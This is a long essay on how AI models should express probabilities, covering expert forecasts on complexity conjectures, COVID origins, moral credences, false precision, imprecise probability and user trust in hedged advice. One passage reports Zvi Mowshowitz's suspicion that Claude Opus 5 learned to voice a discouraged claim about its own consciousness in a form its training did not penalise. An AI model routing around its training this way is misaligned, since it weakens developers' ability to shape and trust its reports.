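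Riemann's opinion, which most mathematicians shared, turned out to be right. Someone who had put the hypothesis at 95 percent would have a Brier score of 0.0025, close to perfect, but a 10 percent forecast of a proof in 2026 would score 0.81. A forecast of whether a conjecture is true can succeed even when a forecast of when it will be proved fails badly. Gasarch's forecast was also wrong about the timing of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. In January 2026 Gasarch expected a proof in 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released one that October, according to Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

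### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Opinion was less reliable on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer must assign true or false to each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. ETH is the claim that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) time for some fixed *c* above zero. Roughly, adding a fixed number of variables would always double the work, however large the puzzle already was.

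In late October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic then released its own refutation, and other researchers posted simpler versions. By late November, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), there was an elementary one.

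Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems were hard. For example, if ETH were true, the obvious way to find *k* mutually connected points in a network would be close to the best possible. The theorem "if ETH, then this problem is hard" is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the problem is hard. As Fortnow notes, that doesn't make the problem easy. A model that had learned the conclusion without the condition would now be overconfident that many of these problems are hard.

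Nobody had measured how confident experts had been. A respondent to the 2019 poll suggested asking about ETH, and Gasarch offered to do so next time. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which Gasarch published after the refutation, includes a draft from about 2024 that describes ETH as "widely believed". But *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an undated talk abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, found no consensus on ETH or on a stronger version called SETH. A model asked about expert opinion in 2025 could have given either description, depending on which source it drew on.

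Gasarch's draft also endorsed two similar conjectures about the fastest possible algorithms for 3SUM (finding three numbers that add up to zero) and for finding the shortest paths in a network. Anthropic's models refuted both in October. Only the Unique Games Conjecture was true, so Gasarch counted one success in four. If Gasarch had given each of the four a 90 percent chance, the average Brier score would have been 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

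That score exaggerates how overconfident experts were. One fast algorithm refutes a conjecture that a problem is hard, but proving the conjecture means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. A proof of ETH would also have proved P ≠ NP. Suppose experts are 90 percent confident in each of 100 such conjectures and are perfectly calibrated, so 90 are true. If nobody can yet prove the true ones, and researchers refute five of the other ten, the record will show five settled conjectures, all of them false. The Unique Games Conjecture could be proved without settling P versus NP. It says that a problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and researchers can show this by translating one problem into another.

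Ryan Williams had joked about this asymmetry years earlier in slides titled *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Williams described disbelief in SETH as a minority opinion but saw no chance of being proved wrong in this lifetime. SETH implies ETH, so the refutation of ETH also refuted SETH, as Williams had expected.

### What the refutation means for P versus NP

If P = NP, then ETH must be false, so anyone who learns that ETH is false should raise their probability that P = NP. If they had given P = NP a 1 percent chance and ETH a 10 percent chance of being false, their new probability should be 1 percent divided by 10 percent, or 10 percent, assuming they learn nothing else.

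Fortnow points out, however, that the new algorithm is nowhere near fast enough to show that P = NP, and that it gives nothing new for some well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. A much smaller increase in the estimate for P = NP is therefore reasonable, but a model that accepts the refutation and doesn't change its estimate at all should be able to explain why.

Models may also have relied on ETH more directly. Opper, an AI company, published a model's argument for P ≠ NP that listed ETH among the "results" supporting it, although ETH is an unproved assumption. The argument also cited polls of experts, many of whom may have held their views for similar reasons. A model that counts these two connected pieces of evidence as independent will be too confident.

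A forecast can still be a better answer to an open problem than "nobody knows". Barak (2012) argues in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that researchers can be too sceptical if they discard all evidence short of a proof. Sometimes the evidence already rules out most answers. For example, mathematicians knew for decades that the smallest number of colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour is between 4 and 7. A proof in 2018 raised the lower bound to 5, and OpenAI raised it to 6, according to Gasarch (2026) in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. A model can therefore say that the number is 6 or 7, which is much more useful than saying it is unknown.

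A model trained in mid-2026 will still call the Riemann hypothesis open unless it searches. Most problems that were open then are still open, and OpenAI's model solved under 10 percent of those it was given, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). But people mostly ask about famous problems, and several of those have been solved. In November, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow gave up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

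### When experts disagree about the evidence

The origin of COVID-19 is also a matter of fact, but no proof will settle it. The virus probably reached people either from an animal or through an accident connected with research. Early samples or laboratory records could still show which, but they may no longer exist.

In 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other researchers on the origin of COVID-19. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77 percent chance and a research accident a 21 percent chance. About one in five put the chance of a non-natural origin at 50 percent or higher.

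A model that reported only the 77 percent average would hide that disagreement. If the sceptical fifth gave a natural origin a 30 percent chance on average, the others must have averaged about 89 percent, and hardly anyone may have believed a figure near 77. Reporting the spread would show users that the dispute is real but lopsided.

A model that reports "what experts think" still has to decide whose opinion counts, and that choice can change the answer. By early 2025, the FBI, the CIA and the US Department of Energy leaned towards a research-related origin, while four other US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural one. Most of them had low confidence. Someone who read only the agencies' verdicts would think the question was close to even, unlike someone who read only the survey.

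If the model gives its own estimate, it has to make that decision openly. It can also give less weight to experts who rely on the same few papers, and more to arguments that have survived criticism. But it may simply be repeating the average of what it has read, much as some forecasting systems copy market prices. The question is still unresolved, so nobody can yet check whether the model's judgement is better than the survey's, and forecasting elections well wouldn't show that it can weigh genetic evidence.

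Giving both the survey result and the model's own estimate is more useful than giving either alone. A model could report the survey's average and spread, then say that it puts the probability of a natural origin at 70 percent and explain what evidence led it to go lower than the average. The user can then see how far the model differs from the researchers and judge whether its reason is good. If the model can't give a reason for differing, it should report only the survey.

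### When people disagree about values

Developers have to decide whether a model should offer a view on the ethics of eating meat. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec favours giving context without taking a stance. The model should describe the main positions fairly, explain the strongest arguments for each, and may decline to give a personal opinion where there is no clear consensus. The rule doesn't apply to factual questions, or to violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should call wrong.

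The best argument for this default is the scale at which chatbots operate. A newspaper columnist who argues against eating meat is one voice among thousands, but a chatbot may give much the same answer to hundreds of millions of people. If it persuaded 1 percent of 100 million users, one company's training decisions would have changed a million minds. If the answer was wrong, no track record would expose the error, as one eventually would with forecasts.

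Anthropic's constitution objects to "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. The best argument for this position is that neutrality can also mislead. If a model finds one argument for eating meat much weaker than the others but presents them all as equally strong, it misstates its own assessment. It also gives little help to someone who has already read both sides and wants to know where an argument fails. A person deciding whether to tell a dying relative the truth may want advice, and a list of ethical theories would not help them decide.

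In practice, the two companies are closer than this contrast suggests. Anthropic also wants Claude to be balanced on contested political and moral questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic would consider it cowardly to pass off a vague answer as a complete one, but not to withhold a view openly.

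Both approaches let a model give definite answers to the factual parts of a moral question, such as whether fish feel pain. A model can also point out that someone's conclusion doesn't follow from their own principles. It can do both without telling the user how to weigh an animal's suffering against a person's enjoyment.

### Is a moral credence like a forecast?

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty assign probabilities, called credences, to moral views. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should weight each view's recommendations by their credence in that view, at least when the views can be compared.

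Suppose a diner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that eating meat is seriously wrong, and counts a serious wrong as a loss of 100 and a less enjoyable dinner as a loss of 10. Eating meat then has an expected loss of 20, compared with 10 for eating vegetables, so the diner should choose the vegetables. The same is true at any probability above 10 percent. A traveller deciding whether to buy protection against a strike can use the same arithmetic.

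The traveller's losses were both in money, though, while the diner had to invent a common scale. Someone who thinks of each meal as sharing in a killing might put the loss at 10,000, and a credence of just over 0.1 percent would then be enough to decide against the meal. For moral views that can't be put on one scale, MacAskill and his co-authors propose something closer to voting. Other philosophers reject the whole approach. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, for example, argue that what a person ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, not on how confident the person is in them. And on some accounts moral statements express attitudes, so it is unclear what a 20 percent credence in one would mean.

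Moral credences can be inconsistent, as when someone gives 70 percent both to "eating meat is wrong" and to "eating meat is permissible". But nobody can check their calibration, since there is no outcome to record. People could score a model's forecast of what most philosophers will believe in 2050, but a good score would only show that the model was good at predicting opinion, which can move in the wrong direction.

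A moral credence can guide a decision as a forecast can, but it has no track record to show whether it should be trusted. A user who already has moral credences can reasonably ask a model to work out what they imply. Instead of supplying its own credences, the model would do better to show how the answer depends on the user's values, for example by explaining how much weight animal suffering would need for eating meat to be wrong.

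### The chance that Claude is conscious

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, said the model would give itself a 15 to 20 percent probability of being conscious (quoted in *The Memo*, lifearchitect, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* reported the figure as the model's probability of being *sentient*, and noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had declined to rule consciousness out. Many writers use "sentient" more narrowly, for a being that can feel pleasure or pain, and in that sense the article applied the figure to a different property.

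In 2025 Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, said that he and two colleagues had given estimates of 0.15, 1.5 and 15 percent for the chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was conscious. The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, although all three worked at the same company and could discuss the same evidence.

People who agree about a model can still give different probabilities that it is conscious, because they disagree about theories of consciousness. Suppose one person gives a 40 percent probability to theories on which consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, and thinks Claude has a 40 percent chance of meeting those theories' conditions. If Claude has no chance of being conscious on any other theory, the overall probability is 16 percent. A second person agrees about Claude but gives those theories only 10 percent, so their overall probability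 is 4 percent. More research on Claude wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about what consciousness is.

Later estimates concern yet another question, whether the model is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Claude Opus 5 put the chance at 41 percent, compared with 24 percent for another Anthropic model, Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic attributes the higher figure to Opus 5's view that it could deserve moral consideration without being conscious. The increase from Opus 4.6's estimate, which was between 15 and 20 percent, therefore shouldn't be read as growing evidence of consciousness.

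Mowshowitz suspects instead that Opus 5 had learned not to claim consciousness and was expressing something similar in a way that training hadn't discouraged. He regards higher figures as a good sign, since models have reason to think they might be conscious, and one that never says so has probably been trained not to. On this argument, the number is better evidence about the model's training than about its experience.

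After Anthropic also gave Opus 5 a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents, the model's estimate fell to between 15 and 35 percent. Mowshowitz called this stacking the deck. The documents may have contained real evidence about how the model works, but they may also have shown it which answer its developer expected. Readers can't tell from the drop alone which of these caused it.

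A more basic problem with asking the model is that Claude learned to talk about consciousness from human writing and further training by Anthropic. If that training would lead it to answer "15 percent" whether or not it was conscious, its answer is not evidence either way. Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise some of this. In a conversation quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven*, it gave a 30 percent chance that it was a different Claude model, relabelled, and a 15 percent chance that it was conscious, and said it was more confident in the first number. Anthropic could check its records to find out whether the model was relabelled, but no records could settle whether it was conscious.

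When a user asks Claude whether it is conscious, answering only "15 percent" leaves out most of what matters. Claude could explain that the answer is probably no if consciousness requires a living body, and could be yes if it depends only on how a system processes information. It could add that its own reports are weak evidence because training shaped them. If the user still wants a number, Claude can give one along with the weight it puts on each theory, so that someone who weighs the theories differently can work out their own number.

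## When is a probability more precise than its evidence?

When a model puts the chance that it is conscious at 15 percent, or the chance of a rail strike at 35 percent, some people will object that nobody can know that. Astral Codex Ten ranks this among the most common and the worst objections to forecasting. It gives the example of an 11 percent chance that a candidate called Smith will win an election, which people dismiss as too precise and fake-sounding.

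The objection of "false precision" is ambiguous because the term can mean any of four faults, each of which needs a different check.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | Only 15 strikes follow 100 forecasts of 35 percent | Compare forecasts with outcomes |
| Empty digits | 35.4 percent is no more accurate than 35 | Round the forecasts and score them again |
| Instability | The same question gets 35 percent, then 50 | Ask again, in the same words and in others |
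| No possible test | A 15 percent chance that a model is conscious | Ask what event would settle it |

A forecast can have one of these faults without the others. If a model answers 47.31 percent to every question and about 47 percent of the events happen, its forecasts are stable and well calibrated, but the ".31" adds no information.

### The rounding test

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story and test whether numbers carry more information than such phrases.

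They made forecasts coarser to see whether the scores would get worse. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 75. With three it becomes 83, and with seven it becomes 64. If the forecasters had only a rough sense of the odds, this rounding should not worsen their scores, and it might even improve them by moderating forecasts that were too extreme.

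Two bins roughly match phrases such as "we judge that", which convey only that something is likely. Three bins match low, moderate and high confidence, and seven match the scales of phrases that US intelligence analysts use. The table shows how much rounding raised the Brier score on the median question.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
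| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

Apart from the 0.2 percent, which could be chance, every group lost accuracy at every level of rounding. The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their scores were close to zero before rounding. If a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance to something that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625.

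The official scale that US intelligence adopted in 2015 also has seven phrases, but it gives narrow bins to the extremes, 1 to 5 percent and 95 to 99 percent. Rounding to that scale worsened the superforecasters' median score by only 1.7 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for seven equal bins. Much of their gain from precision therefore came from distinguishing very unlikely events from merely unlikely ones.

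For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly *improved* the score on the median question, presumably because many of those forecasts were overconfident. A developer who tries the test on a model should therefore correct the model's calibration first. Otherwise, rounding may reduce overconfidence while also removing information, and the two effects on the score will partly cancel out.

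Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding stopped measurably reducing accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, which makes each bin about 9 percentage points wide. This is good evidence that superforecasters could tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent one, but it doesn't show that their forecasts of 62 percent were more accurate than 60 percent would have been. An hour of randomly assigned training in probability raised the number by about two-thirds of a bin. Education and numeracy made no measurable difference. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results may not apply to forecasts for 2040.

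### What a two-point error costs

Under Brier's formula, where lower scores are better, reporting *q* when the right probability is *p* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected score. Reporting 0.60 when the right probability is 0.62 therefore adds 0.0004 to an unavoidable 0.2356.

A difference this small is nearly impossible to detect. On a single event, the scores for 0.60 and 0.62 typically differ by about 0.02, and the outcome determines which is better. The average advantage of 0.62 would reach twice its standard error, the usual bar for ruling out chance, only after about 9,400 independent events. The rounding test can therefore catch a forecaster whose tens digit carries no information, but it can rarely show whether the units digit carries any. The units digit also matters little to the score, since rounding correct forecasts to the nearest 10 percent worsens it by about 0.0008 on average.

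The choice of score matters much more near zero. Calling a 3 percent risk zero raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0009. The logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability given to whatever happened, so it is infinite if an event the forecaster ruled out happens. Someone who calls 100 independent 3 percent risks zero has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Friedman and colleagues had to replace the zeros and ones in their data (19 percent of forecasts) with 1 and 99 percent before they could use the logarithmic score.

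Smaller errors show the same difference. Reporting 1 percent for a 3 percent risk and reporting 60 percent for a 62 percent chance are both two-point errors, and the Brier score penalizes them equally. The logarithmic score penalizes the first about 16 times as much, because 1 percent is only a third of the actual risk.

Some decisions also depend on small differences between low probabilities. A person who would lose 10,000 and can buy full protection for 60 should buy it if the chance of loss is above 0.6 percent. They will buy it at 3 percent or 1 percent, but not if a model has rounded the risk to zero. A sensible model would round to the nearest 5 or 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale and keep more digits near the ends, where the difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300 can change the decision.

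Another precaution is to forbid extreme forecasts. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) can't submit a forecast below 2 percent or above 98 percent. This prevents very bad scores, but it also makes the system report a real risk of 1 in 1,000 as at least 1 in 50.

### Does some uncertainty have no number?

The rounding test assumes that each question has a right probability, which a forecast can be closer to or further from. Some economists have argued that many of the most important questions have no such probability.

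Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, divided probabilities into three kinds. People can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. They can find the chance that a building will burn down by counting fires in similar buildings. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no valid group of cases to count, because the situation is nearly unique, and can only make what Knight called an estimate. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

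Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He treated roulette as measurable and even the weather as only moderately uncertain. But he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of wealthy people in 1970.

Knight's argument has an exception that applies well to forecasting systems. Even without similar factories to count, one can count how often the same person's past judgements were right. Knight thought that businesspeople constantly do this informally when they decide whom to trust, and that tabulating the results turns an estimate into a statistical probability. A forecasting tournament tabulates such results. If 35 percent of the events that a model gave a 35 percent chance have happened, its next 35 percent forecast has a basis in frequency even when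 the event has no precedent. The exception doesn't help with forecasts for 2040, because no model has a record on questions that far ahead.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention another reply, that every event is unique in some way and the answer depends on which class one puts it in. This is true of both fires and factories, and Knight accepted that the difference between them is one of degree.

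### Two urns

Ellsberg (1961) sharpened the objection in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with a choice between two urns. One contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the other contains 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but many would rather draw from the second urn, whichever colour they bet on.

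No probabilities fit those choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red with the second urn seems to think the chance of red in the first is below 50 percent. Preferring the second urn for black as well implies that the chance of black in the first is also below 50 percent. The two chances then add up to less than 100 percent, although every ball is red or black.

Ellsberg tried the problem on leading economists and statisticians, and several kept to their choices after thinking them over, so confusion alone doesn't explain them. One of these people was Leonard Savage, whose own theory the choices violated. Ellsberg proposed that people also care about the *ambiguity* of their information, meaning how scanty, unreliable or conflicting it is. He suggested that in ambiguous situations, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. *Ambiguity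 and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes such behaviour as ubiquitous in the real world.

Ellsberg did not favor "we do not know" as an answer, though. He discusses a puzzle from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, in which two cricket captains roll a die to decide who bats first. Australia bats first if it shows a one, and England does otherwise. Shackle held that the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" is that we don't know. Ellsberg answered that England probably will, and that he would offer good odds on it.

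A model that forecasts 50 percent for a draw from either urn gives the best single number, but that number doesn't show that new evidence would change one forecast and not the other. Suppose every possible mix in the unknown urn is equally likely, and someone draws a red ball and puts it back. The chance that the next ball is red rises to 67 percent for that urn, but would stay at 50 percent for the urn with 50 of each color.

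### Giving a range of probabilities

Imprecise probability can express the difference by replacing the single probability with a set of them. The chance of red is exactly 50 percent for the known urn and anywhere from 0 to 100 percent for the unknown one. For a rail strike, a model with little evidence might give a range of 20 to 50 percent.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. The traveller who should buy protection if the probability is above 20 percent can act on "25 to 45 percent". But if the range is 10 to 35 percent, the expected cost of going without protection is between 30 and 105, which may be more or less than the 60 that protection costs. The traveller then needs an extra rule. A very cautious one is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected cost, which here is buying protection.

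The main difficulty with ranges is scoring them so that a model does best by reporting its honest range. For example, if a model's honest range for the strike is 20 to 50 percent, the Brier score could be applied in three simple ways.

- *Use the less favourable end.* If the strike happens, the range counts as 20 percent and scores 0.64. If it doesn't, the range counts as 50 percent and scores 0.25. A flat 35 percent would score about 0.42 or 0.12, which is better either way, so the model should never give a range.
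- *Use the more favourable end.* Now "0 to 100 percent" gets a perfect score every time.
- *Use the midpoint.* "20 to 50", "34 to 36" and "0 to 70" all score the same, so the model has no reason to state the width honestly.

A proper scoring rule, however sophisticated, rewards honesty only if the forecaster can calculate a single expected score for each possible report. If the forecaster's belief is a range of probabilities, each report has a range of expected scores, and often no report is clearly best.

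This difficulty doesn't affect ranges for quantities, such as "80 percent likely to last between two and six days". A standard score for such a range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true figure falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Extending the top of the range by a day adds one point, but removes ten if the strike lasts at least a day beyond the old top. The extension improves the expected score until the chance of the strike outlasting the range falls to 10 percent. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure, which matches the model's stated probability.

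Friedman and colleagues hold that people should not reduce uncertainty about a quantity to a single number, but that it is right to do this with uncertainty about a probability. For example, if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 percent, they treat it as 50 percent.

### The traveller still has to choose

Bayesians, who hold that rational uncertainty always takes the form of probabilities, reply to Knight and Keynes that people must act anyway. The traveller will either buy protection or not, and either choice makes sense only given some view of how likely a strike is. Friedman and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that it is likely enough to succeed to make it worthwhile.

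The sceptics conceded much of this. Straight after "We simply do not know", Keynes wrote that practical people have to behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability. Knight accepted that someone betting on an urn of unknown contents would have to treat the colours as equally likely. (Ellsberg's results contradict him, since many people avoid that urn if they can.)

But having to choose doesn't by itself produce a precise number. Paying 60 to avoid a loss of 300 shows only that the traveller thinks the chance of a strike is at least 20 percent. To find out whether they think it is 35 percent, somebody would have to raise the price gradually and see whether they stopped buying at 105. Many people have no such definite limit. They would pay 60, refuse to pay 150, and hesitate in between, which is much like believing that the chance is between 20 and 50 percent.

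A model can strike a good compromise by giving a single probability together with what would change it. For example, it could answer "about 35 percent, but next week's union ballot will probably move that to 80 or to 10". The single figure can be used in a decision and scored later, and the rest shows how little evidence supports it. The figures also have to be consistent. If those are the only two possibilities, a present estimate of 35 percent implies a 36 percent chance that the ballot goes in favour of a strike. A model that gives the ballot a 70 percent chance of passing should already put its estimate at 59 percent.

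### How steady are models' numbers?

Models' calibration varies with the task, so the same correction won't work for every kind of question. The studies described earlier found some models far too confident about obscure facts, while a forecasting system's raw estimates were too close to 50 percent.

Round numbers are common in people's forecasts. In Friedman and colleagues' data, 49 percent of forecasts were multiples of 10 and 25 percent were other multiples of 5. If forecasts were spread evenly over the whole percentages, those shares would be about 11 and 10 percent. Models can also favor round numbers. One that researchers had trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 10. Sometimes researchers impose a coarse scale. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) asked models to rate likelihood from 1 to 10, so no answer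 could be finer than that.

They also found that the models often fell back on cautious or generic values. When given a relevant news item, the models tended to adjust their forecasts in the right direction, but by much less than the crowd on Metaculus. The crowd may itself have been wrong, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests a kind of false precision that rounding can't detect. If a model gives 60 percent both before and after important news, that figure may be a default value more than an estimate based on the evidence.

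Murphy measured how much forecasts varied when the same system answered each question five times, searching the web separately each time. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the standard deviation between runs averaged 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash, even though the prompt included the crowd's forecast.

Murphy then had the model keep a running record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. The variation fell to about 3 points for both Gemini models, and their forecasts on these questions became more accurate. Even with the record, five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on one question started at 50 percent and spread to a standard deviation of 20 points as their searches turned up different evidence. For GPT-5.4, the record made the forecasts slightly less stable and had no clear effect on accuracy. Murphy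 doesn't know why the models differed.

Averaging several runs also helps, but it adds digits that the forecasts don't support. Runs of 30, 35, 40, 35 and 37 percent average 35.4, and another five runs could easily average 34 or 37. If single runs vary by 9 points, the average of five still varies by about 4, so a system like this should not report tenths of a percent in the middle of the scale.

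A prompt's instructions can also affect how far a model's forecasts are from 50 percent and how accurate they are. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 forecasting questions. With the plainest prompt, forecasts were on average 13 points away from 50 percent. With an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, the distance rose to 20 points and the forecasts became significantly less accurate. A warning against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, reduced the distance to 12 points without a detectable effect on accuracy.

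Most of the other prompts didn't detectably change accuracy either, including one meant to counter a bias towards round numbers. So a user who adds "reason like a Bayesian" may get a bolder forecast with no more evidence behind it. These models are old, and newer ones may be less affected by such prompts.

### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors in a model's probabilities can be detected before the outcome is known. The simplest check is to ask for the chance of a strike and, in a separate conversation, the chance of no strike, which should add up to 100 percent. Ellsberg's urn problem applies the same check to people's bets.

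Suppose a model's forecast is 35 percent for a strike and 75 percent for no strike. The total is 110 percent, so at least one figure is wrong. Taking 5 points off each gives 30 and 70. If there is a strike, the squared errors for the two figures add up to 0.985 before the correction and 0.980 after it. If there isn't, they add up to 0.185 before and 0.180 after. The corrected pair has a lower total error in both cases, so the developer can correct the figures without waiting for the outcome.

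Other checks work the same way. A strike in the next week can't be more likely than a strike in the next month. A strike that closes the airport line can't be more likely than a strike of any kind. The chance that the ballot passes, multiplied by the chance of a strike if it does, can't exceed the overall chance of a strike.

A single pair of answers that adds up to 110 percent proves little when the model is unstable. If each answer varies by 9 points from run to run, the sum of two answers varies by about 13, so the extra 10 points could easily be chance. A tester would need to ask each question many times. If the average answers still add up to 110 percent, the wording is biasing the model's answers, perhaps towards agreeing with whatever the question suggests. The two questions also have to be exact opposites. "Will the trains run normally?" isn't the opposite of "Will there be a strike?",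 because snow can stop trains too.

Probabilities must pass such checks to be good, but passing is far from enough. A model that gives a 90 percent chance of a strike and a 10 percent chance of no strike is consistent even if a strike is very unlikely. A model that answers 50 percent to both questions also passes, even if it has no information about railways.

### Respiratory infections in 2040

All four faults come up in the forecasts that Astral Codex Ten requested on whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7 percent, Preseen's gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10 percent.

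The human forecaster said that the answer depended on an ambiguity in the question's wording. For example, halving the total number of colds is a different target from halving the number of people who catch one in a given year. Part of the forecaster's range therefore comes from the question, so the range isn't quite an imprecise probability. A clearer question would narrow it without any new evidence about medicine.

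The 1.8-point difference between the two systems is too small to matter. If 8.8 percent is right, saying 7 percent worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0003. A donor whose threshold for going ahead is 1 percent, or 20 percent, would make the same decision with either figure. Running either system again might well change its answer by as much.

The reasoning behind the 7 percent, that several difficult steps would all have to succeed, can't support much precision either. If there are four such steps and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before, the overall chance is about 6 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, the overall chance is about 13 percent. Few people could say whether 50 or 60 percent is closer for a nasal spray that nobody has invented yet.

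The agreement is better evidence for the method than for the figure, because the forecasters may share an assumption, such as that AI won't transform medicine first. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that it will, and that infections would then have a 30 percent chance of halving. If the chance is 7 percent otherwise, the overall chance is about 13 percent, which is outside the human's range. Forecasters who ignored this possibility would have agreed on 7 percent whether or not it was real, so their agreement isn't evidence either way. Keynes noticed something similar in markets, where people who distrust their own judgement copy everyone else's, creating a convention that can collapse suddenly.

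How close two forecasts are also depends on whether one measures their difference or their ratio. The same two systems gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. Those figures are even closer in percentage points, but the second is more than double the first and implies more than double the expected benefit of working towards the treaty. The blog's author, who supports that effort, set both forecasts aside, arguing that such questions are unlike the ones on which the systems have proved themselves. That doubt is fair given their record, though people tend to raise it when they dislike the answer.

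The outcome in 2040 won't do much to settle whether 7 percent or 8.8 percent was the better estimate. If infections don't halve, 7 percent will score slightly better, but a forecast of zero would have scored better than either. There may be no result to score, because the US doesn't routinely count colds across the population and the pandemic distorted the figures for recent years, according to the output of FutureSearch's system.

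Some checks are possible sooner. Someone could ask each system for the chance that infections fall by at least a quarter by 2040, which must be at least as high as its chance that they halve. They could also score its forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether a spray that prevents colds will pass a large trial by 2030. A model asked the original question could reasonably say "roughly 5 to 10 percent, or about 7 if you need one figure, assuming AI doesn't transform medicine first", and add that the result may be impossible to measure.

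## How do people respond to estimates, hedges and "I don't know"?

An answer such as "roughly 5 to 10 percent, or about 7 if you need one figure" helps a donor only if the donor understands it and trusts it enough to use it. Some people might take the range as a sign that the model doesn't know, and turn to a source that sounds more certain. Researchers studied these reactions with human advisers and official statistics before chatbots were common, and have more recently run similar trials with language models.

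### Uncertain advice from people

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range, stating a probability or calling one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, most favoured those who included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

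An adviser can therefore say "35 percent" without losing respect, as long as they don't sound unsure of themselves. Chicago Booth mentions one exception, that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". This complicates OpenAI's default of preferring ordinary language to percentages, because the obvious wording for a 35 percent chance is "probably not".

In all but one of the studies that Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe, participants were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Adding a range may therefore make a forecast more persuasive, even if the forecast is bad.

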